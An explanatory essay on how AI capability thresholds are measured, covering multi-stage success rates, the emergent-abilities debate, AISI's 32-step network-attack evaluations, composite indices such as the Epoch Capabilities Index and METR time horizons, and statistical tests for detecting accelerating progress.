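*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which every stage must succeed from tasks in which any one of several routes is enough. When every stage must succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the stages' chances, which differ because some stages are harder than others. This holds even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each chance is the chance of passing that stage after passing all the earlier ones. The result becomes unreliable if an evaluator tests the stages separately and assumes that agents will do equally well on them in the middle of a long task.

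Consider a research project with five stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. Suppose three successive AI models have the following success rates, with interpretation as the weak stage.

| Model | First four stages, each | Interpretation | Average across stages | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 48% | 0.3% |
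| B | 95% | 2% | 76% | 1.6% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 92% | 65% |

Model B improves greatly on model A by any stage-by-stage measure, yet it still almost never completes a project. Model C raises the average across stages by less, but it raises the success rate on whole projects by 64 points. Most of that jump depended on the earlier gains, though an observer who watched only completed projects would credit model C with the breakthrough. If interpretation had improved first, while the other stages remained at 60%, the success rate would have reached only about 10%.

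Alternative routes, by contrast, tend to make an ability arrive earlier and more gradually, because progress on any route helps immediately. If two independent routes succeed with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With three independent routes that each work half the time, the chance is 88%. A new route can also remove a bottleneck, for example when someone gives the agent a calculator instead of waiting for its arithmetic to improve. But if every route passes through one difficult stage, extra routes don't help with that stage.

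Repeated attempts also provide alternative routes to success. An agent that gets 90% of steps right finishes a 32-step task only about 3% of the time. If the task is to find a mathematical proof that a computer can check, a mathematician can discard the failures and run the agent again. Twenty independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one valid proof. The same agent would be useless where failures are costly or hard to recognise, as in medical treatment.

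*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies bottleneck reasoning to AI as a whole. It suggests that human intelligence may have needed several factors, each of which had to be good enough, and that AI might likewise make a large practical jump when the last one becomes good enough. Better long-term memory is one candidate for that last factor. The arithmetic shows that such a jump is possible, but not that general intelligence has this structure, and AI may have ways around weaknesses that our ancestors couldn't avoid. The page itself says that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

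### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They collected results for models of different sizes from several families. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

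Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If an answer has five tokens and the scorer accepts only a perfect match, the score follows the product model. Raising the success rate per token from 50% to 90% then raises the score from 3% to 59%.

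"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. First, it rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong tokens instead of using exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. The sharp jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smaller models' exact-match scores were above zero. Second, it surveyed claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match. Third, it created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing scoring rules that gave no credit for near misses.

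Wei replied that exact match is often the right measure, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and the correct digits don't help the user. This is convincing about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the jumps were unpredictable. Both sides can be right, because the ability people care about can appear suddenly while a measurement of its parts improves smoothly. Sinha and colleagues later used the same formula as Schaeffer's group for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that the rapid growth in the length of tasks models can complete is real progress that single-step scores don't show.

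Another line of work compared models' performance with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of their size. Wei and colleagues had already observed that loss on some tasks kept improving while models' scores stayed flat. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well. On MMLU and some mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. This happened even under scoring rules that gave partial credit, so scoring doesn't explain every jump. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and way of dividing text into tokens.

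### A 32-step test

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, observed a jump on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's next model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts.

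The product model fits these numbers reasonably well. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step. Each run would then have a 21% chance of finishing, and all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time. An average of 22 steps implies a success rate of 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing, which makes three successes in ten a plausible result. If the model is right, a gain of little more than two percentage points per step was enough to go from no finished runs in ten to three.

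But in the real test, agents could retry a failed step until they ran out of tokens, and they were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million. The steps also weren't equally hard. Opus 4.6 could have averaged 16 because its runs ended at many different points, as the product model implies, or because most of them got stuck at the same difficult stage. The two averages don't show which happened, but a count of where each run ended could.

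This isn't a clean example of steady gains either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did much better on shorter, separate cyber tasks than earlier trends implied, so the underlying skills had themselves improved by an unusually large amount.

AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. Results on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely, since the first checkpoint never completed it and the later one did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much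 stronger, and suggests that people disagreed about Mythos partly because they were discussing different versions.

None of these tests included active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

Anterola and colleagues propose making the first full completion of the 32-step test a threshold for stronger safeguards. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't help with the type of interval they choose, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts). The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold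 40% of the time in ten attempts and more than 99% of the time in a hundred. Requiring a minimum success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to justify but would reduce the effect of luck.

### What a forecaster would need to measure

The average number of steps completed can badly mislead a forecaster. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps, and treating that as a 50% success rate per step would have put its chance of finishing at about one in four billion. The useful figure is the proportion of runs reaching each step that then pass it. Multiplying these proportions gives the chance of finishing, and tracking each one across several models shows which stages are improving and which are bottlenecks.

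Even good data on individual steps leave a wide margin of error in estimating whether a model will finish a long task. Suppose an evaluator observes 320 attempts at individual steps and finds a 98% success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 96.5% to 99.5%, so the chance of finishing a 32-step task could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. A forecaster could use such data to warn that a model is close to completing the task, but not to predict which release will complete it.

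Late stages need their own tests, because agents that fail early never reach them. In Cooling Tower, the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial control systems, the test's main subject. AISI acknowledged that the failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with those systems. Starting some runs with the earlier stages already complete would show whether the early obstacle was the only one left. If it was, one modest improvement could be enough for the model to finish the whole task.

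Partial-credit scores can show progress even when no attempt completes the full task. As a simpler method for ordinary users, One Useful Thing recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and retesting them with each new model. The list would be more useful for forecasting if users recorded how far each attempt got, not just whether it succeeded. Forecasters should also ask whether a better harness, a larger token budget or human help could get an agent past its weakest stage, since any of these can produce a jump without a new model.

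## Combining many benchmark scores into one number

In the last section, we multiplied success rates because one failed step can ruin a whole task. People who sum up an AI system's abilities in a single number usually add scores instead, so a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Either kind of composite index is convenient for setting a threshold, since it reduces many results to one number. But the same results can put a system above or below the threshold, depending on how we combine them.

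### Averages that forgive a weakness

Suppose a system needs an average of 80 across ten domains to pass, and it scores 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the usual average, is 90, so it passes. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, which is 0 because one of the scores is 0, so under this measure the system fails.

An average is compensatory if high scores can make up for a very low one, and non-compensatory if they can't. The choice matters most when the weakest score is close to zero:

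| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 93 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean suits abilities that can substitute for one another. For example, a system that is bad at mental arithmetic loses little if it is good at using a calculator. The geometric mean suits abilities that are useful only together, like those needed for the five stages of the research project in the last section.

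*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines scores across ten domains using an arithmetic mean. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different mental tests vary together. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

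| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

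A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero, and none came from storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero. The totals are well out of date as a guide to the best systems, but people still use them. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI* (2026), gives the same two examples, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its domain scores from the original table.

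Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would earn nine points towards AGI for its speed, although it couldn't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% but 0% on memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

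Their definition avoids this problem at the threshold itself, because an average of 100 requires 100 in every domain. The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean affects only how far a system appears to be from that threshold, and whether it meets a lower one. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, has used a lower threshold in a forecast. He gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. With ten equally weighted domains, a model could reach an arithmetic mean of 95% by scoring 50% in one domain and 100% in the rest. To guarantee at least 90% in every domain, the threshold would have to be 99%.

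### A stricter average and its own arbitrary choices

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that depends less on any one choice of average. It uses the generalised mean, which raises every score to a power *p*, averages the results and then takes the *p*-th root:

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very negative values it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%, against 27% and 58% with an arithmetic mean. (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

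GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 for memory storage. Fourati reports 16%, after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. If the replacement had been 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the overall score about 36% instead of 24%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on a replacement value that can't be determined from the test results, since it would be hard to design a memory test that could distinguish 1% of human ability from none.

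Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. Observers following different averages would therefore disagree about whether the improvement was a small gain or a breakthrough.

Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because an easier benchmark would have favoured the arithmetic mean, and two models are too few to show which average predicts better.

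Strictly non-compensatory averages also give the wrong result for some people. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. No formula can determine which abilities are essential. The result also depends on how finely the test's designers divide the abilities. GPT-5 earned 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on adaptation, one of that domain's five parts. A geometric mean of the five parts, with the original weights, gives 19%.

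*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the underlying psychological theory determines which domains are included, but that how to weight and combine them is a matter of choice, even where that choice affects the verdict. Anyone who declares AGI based on such a score is relying on those choices as well as on the model's abilities.

### Treating benchmarks as voters

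Averaging scores treats ten points on one benchmark as equal to ten points on another. One way to avoid this is to use only the order in which each benchmark ranks the models. Combining the rankings is then like combining ballots from voters who rank candidates, a problem economists have studied for decades.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always meet four reasonable conditions:

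- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, then A ranks above B overall.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they place anyone else.
- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes the theorem as a trade-off in which a designer must give up at least one desirable property. People who rank AI models often give up the third. Suppose five benchmarks compare two models. Model A wins three and model B wins two, so A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Then someone adds model C, which does worse than B on every benchmark but better than A on the two that A lost. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks first.

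| Model | Rank on three benchmarks | Rank on the other two | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed or has new results. A majority vote would keep A ahead of B, but it can fail the first condition by ranking the models in a cycle. If the coding benchmark ranks three models in the order A, B, C, the mathematics benchmark ranks them B, C, A and the writing benchmark ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three benchmarks put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no model is the best.

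Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this comparison to existing AI benchmarks in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (2024). They found that the more model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes, such as adding another model, alter the overall ranking. If every task ranked the models identically, adding a model could not reverse the order of two others, but one task would be enough to rank them. A test of general ability needs varied tasks, which make its overall ranking less stable.

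Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to methods that use the size of each score as well as the ranking of the models. Those methods need a way to convert points on one benchmark into points on another, and the ECI provides one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI also has to deal with missing results. Most developers and researchers test a model on only a few benchmarks, and a model tested mostly on hard ones would have a misleadingly low average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who answered different questions. The method treats each benchmark as one question that a model can get partly right.

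They predict a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%.

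On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart in capability. If the discrimination were 2, scores would rise twice as quickly with capability, and the same scores would put the models only 1.5 units apart. A percentage point also represents a larger gain in capability near 100% than near 50%. With a discrimination of 1, the first unit above the benchmark's difficulty raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, the second to 88% and the third to 95%.

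The method can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model P has been tested only on an easy benchmark, model R only on a hard one, and model Q on both. Suppose also that both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. On the easy benchmark, P scores 50% and Q scores 88%, so Q is two units more capable than P. On the hard one, Q scores 27% and R scores 73%, so R is two units more capable than Q and four more than P. Q's scores also imply that the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one, so P should score about 5% on the hard one.

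In practice one shared model isn't enough, because every score contains some noise and the discriminations are also unknown. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

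This procedure can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore used WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, as the reference point, setting its difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index, where GPT-5 is at 150.

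Percentage differences between index values are therefore meaningless. On the original scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22, a difference of 19%. On the published index, the same two models score 150 and 142, a difference of 6%. Celsius temperatures have the same limitation, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

Even the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a range of about 159 to 165, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with almost the same range. These ranges may also not fully account for differences in how the models were tested. Many of the underlying benchmark scores come from outside Epoch AI, often from tests that gave different models different harnesses, and a harness can change a score greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

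### A general ability and the specialists it hides

Summing up a model in one number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which on the whole they do. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a scale similar to the ECI from 4,605 scores and compared how ten of its main benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

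Ho and colleagues found that their single number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. That somewhat overstates how well the number works, because they had fitted it to the same scores. METR's time horizons provided a better test because they were not used in the fit. The number predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The median *R*² for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62.

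These results are consistent with a dominant general factor, one underlying ability that affects performance on nearly everything, but they don't prove that one exists. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and AI models' scores could rise together in the same way. Developers have made newer models better at coding, mathematics and much else at once, and Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more revealing. Zhu also tried to look for other factors in the variation that capability didn't explain, but too few scores overlapped.

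Some of the differences between models' benchmark results and what their overall scores predict follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things.

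A more extreme specialist could be dangerous without standing out on the index. Suppose ten benchmarks are equally difficult and each has a discrimination of 1. One model scores 50% on all of them. Another scores 88% on the five that involve computer security and 12% on the rest. The method assigns both models the same overall capability, although the second is two units stronger at security. An index can provide early warning of a particular danger only if that danger depends mostly on general ability.

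The choice of benchmarks can also favour models that specialise in one area. If researchers add several hard coding benchmarks to an index, a model that is unusually good at coding will tend to rise relative to other models, even though no model has changed.

### Whether equal steps on the index are equal gains

If one model improves by two points on the ECI and another by four, the second has improved twice as much only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. A scale with this property is an interval scale. Celsius is one, because the difference between 10 and 11 degrees is the same as the difference between 30 and 31. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things is greater.

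There is a good case that capability indices are closer to ordinal scales, because their intervals come largely from assumptions. One assumption is the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve because it is simple and roughly matches how scores rise, but other S-shaped curves could fit about as well. The choice hardly matters for scores in the middle of the range, but it increasingly affects the measured size of a gain as a benchmark approaches saturation. On the logistic curve, the distance in capability between scores of 88% and 99.9% is about 2.5 times the distance between 50% and 88%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, it is only about 1.6 times.

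The method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, apart from differences in difficulty and discrimination. If the shapes can differ in other ways, the scores may still show which models are more capable, but not by how much. New benchmarks make this worse because designers build them to separate the models available at the time. If the method doesn't fully correct for how sharply they separate those models, steady progress can appear to speed up. This is one possible explanation for the acceleration that the ECI shows in 2024.

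Using benchmarks that all have the same discrimination could solve part of the problem. One unit of capability would then change a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, so the scale would have equal intervals in that sense. But the intervals would still measure how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly, and nobody has shown that this is proportional to how good the model is at the work those questions represent.

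Zhu's study shows how much the intervals between scores can matter. It used its capability scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. Six of the ten main benchmarks showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in price shrank from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, the fall shrank from about 40% a year to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

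People often use the ECI as though its intervals were equal. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. The conclusion that researchers tend to test outdated models depends only on how the ECI ranks models. But the paper also describes the gap as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which is meaningful only if the intervals are equal.

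The index's creators accept some of these criticisms. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity and to see whether the results would be informative. They suggest describing progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", but admit that people's intuitions about such a jump are vague. Epoch AI also acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. But it treats a change in the index's trend as a real change in the rate of progress, which is the claim the interval objection casts the most doubt on.

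Some gains can still be compared in size despite this objection. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored nearly 12 points higher than GPT-5. Because GPT-5 Pro lies between the other two, the first gain is part of the second, and no plausible rescaling would make it the larger one. It is much harder to justify saying that the second gain was 40 times the first, or to compare gains of similar size at different points on the scale.

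### Minutes as a unit of capability

METR's time horizons seem to avoid this problem, since minutes have a true zero and are all the same length. METR fits a logistic curve much like the ECI's, in which a model's capability is the logarithm of its time horizon. A task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, so METR doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the models' scores.

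A minute of time horizon is probably not a constant unit of capability. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5, and hardly anyone would describe the two models that way.

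The comparison looks more sensible on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the time horizon counts as one step. Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is about eight doublings ahead of a model with a one-minute horizon. But the choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to be speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability was rising by a steady 0.55 units a year, and that each year's gain corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. The same progress is therefore a straight line on a graph of capability units and a rapidly steepening curve on a graph of time horizons.

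One argument for the logarithmic scale is that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics student might solve a problem in an hour that would take a beginner months of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. The time also depends on a person's background, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for some people. METR found that its engineers did some tasks from their own work about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired for comparison.

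An employer might still prefer the ordinary scale. Companies pay for labour by the hour, so an AI system that can do a whole day's work unaided might be worth much more than one that can do half a day's. But the time horizon doesn't measure that value directly. METR has cautioned that its tasks are fairly tidy and come from software and related fields, and that success on them doesn't necessarily mean success at other work.

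### What an index would need to mark a threshold

The interval objection matters little when the threshold is a fixed level of capability. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores higher than Opus 4.6. Stretching or compressing the scale without changing the order of the models doesn't change which ones the rule covers, so the regulator needs a reliable order but not equal intervals.

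Thresholds for the rate of progress are much more sensitive to the choice of scale. In the trend that Ho and colleagues found, capability rises by the same amount each year, while the minutes added to the time horizon grow more than sevenfold from one year to the next. A policy that took effect when annual progress doubled would never be triggered on the first scale but would be triggered within a year on the second. OpenAI's rate threshold has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide which later improvement is as large as the step from o1 to o3.

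Even when a threshold is set at a fixed level of a composite index, only evidence from outside the index can show that an important, qualitative change happens there. Researchers could give the 32-step network attack from the last section to models with a range of ECI values. If models below 155 almost never finished and models above 160 usually did, a threshold between those values would mark a real difference in what models can do. This result would apply only to that task and the harness used, and a model specialised in computer security might finish the attack at a much lower ECI.

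A safety policy could use the index as a screening test. Any model that scored above a trigger value would then be tested directly for the dangerous abilities. The trigger would be far enough below the range where trouble seems likely to allow for measurement error. The developer would also need to test models that had extra training in a dangerous field, whatever their index.

For AGI, a set of minimum requirements would be clearer than any average, because it shows which abilities people consider essential. If there were a minimum for memory but none for hearing, a system with no long-term memory would not qualify, however well it did elsewhere, but a system that couldn't hear still could. People would still disagree about where to set each minimum, but they would be arguing about a particular ability instead of which kind of average to use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous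 AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines both approaches by taking a weighted geometric mean of ten scores and also requiring a system to pass separate tests to reach each level.

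## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

A new model that scores well above the trend on a composite index may mark a jump or the start of a trend break. A jump is a one-off rise in the level of capability, in which the developer makes one unusually large improvement and progress then returns to its old pace. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, in this case because the developer has started to improve its models faster. Both begin with the same high score, so nobody can tell them apart on the day of the release.

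Thresholds for the rate of progress need a way to separate the two. The index may not have equal intervals, so a ratio between two rates of progress may be less precise than its decimal places imply.

### Fitting two lines

The simplest test fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, called the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the rate of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint.

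Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. Each model gains 3 points over its predecessor, except the latest, which gains 9. If the analyst simply draws each line from the first model in its period to the last, the same scores give three different ratios:

| Where the second line starts | Gains it covers | Average gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release before the latest | 9 | 9 | 3.0 |
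| Two releases before | 3, 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Three releases before | 3, 3, 9 | 5 | 1.7 |

The largest ratio, 3.0, relies on a single gain, so its significance would become clearer with later releases. If the next three models gained 3 points each, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and if they gained 9 points each, it would remain at 3.0.

Instead of choosing a breakpoint, an analyst can have a computer find the one that fits the scores best. Ho and colleagues did this and checked their method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. In a typical trial, they simulated 600 models over ten years, gave each one scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and added noise. In some trials, the models' capability began to rise two, four or eight times as fast partway through. They then estimated capability from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models, and counted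 an acceleration whenever the ratio of the slopes passed a set value.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long, on average, when the noise rose from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In trials where the pace of progress never changed, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose an analyst applies it to twenty periods, and the pace of progress doubled in two of them. Even if the method catches both, it will raise about seven false alarms in the other eighteen, so most of its alarms will be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation,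 and suggest that methods designed for data that arrive over time might do better.

The speed of detection probably doesn't carry over to a single company either, because the simulation had 60 new models a year, while one developer may release only a few a year that set a new record.

### Keeping a running total

One method designed for data that arrive over time is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for use in industrial inspection. The analyst decides in advance how fast progress should be and keeps a running total of how far it exceeds that pace:

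S = max(0, previous S + gain − expected gain − slack)

The slack is a small allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up to an alarm. Taking the larger of zero and the total prevents a slow period from offsetting a later fast one. The alarm is triggered when S reaches a set value.

Suppose the expected gain is 1.2 index points a month, the slack is 0.3 and the alarm height is 1.5. If models start to gain 1.8 points a month, S grows by 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.3 each month. Starting from zero, it reaches 1.5 and sets off the alarm in the fifth month, even though each month's gain was only 0.6 points above the expected gain. If the pace had doubled to 2.4 points a month, the alarm would have gone off in the second month.

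Raising the alarm height to 3 would prevent some false alarms but delay the alarm in the first case to month ten. The slack also limits what the test can detect. If progress were a perfectly regular 1.5 points a month, a quarter faster than expected, S would stay at zero indefinitely.

Developers don't release AI models every month, so a test that measures gains monthly can raise a false alarm. If progress is exactly as expected but the developer releases a model only every third month, the test records gains of 0, 0 and 3.6 points. S stays at zero for two months, then jumps to 2.1 and triggers an alarm. The analyst should instead compare each release with the gain expected since the previous one, here 3.6 points with a slack of 0.9. Normal progress then leaves S at zero, and the faster pace of 1.8 points a month triggers the alarm at the second release, in month six.

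An alarm height of 1.5 would also be far too low for the ECI. A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so one overestimated score could set off the alarm. The analyst would need either more precise scores or a higher alarm height, which would mean a longer wait to detect a change.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of chess programs, which jumped ahead by slightly more than five years of progress in 2007. The measure depends on a judgment about how to extend the old trend, and it leaves out the first appearance of a technology because any rise from zero would count as infinitely many years.

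AI Impacts used this measure to look for jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. It finds ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on some measure, and another five that produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists 53 events as smaller or less clear-cut.

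Some of the largest jumps recorded by *AI Impacts* were in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of earlier progress, and the second, in 1866, equaled 1,335. These numbers are so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. *AI Impacts* also found that penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, so an important invention need not cause a jump in the outcome people care about.

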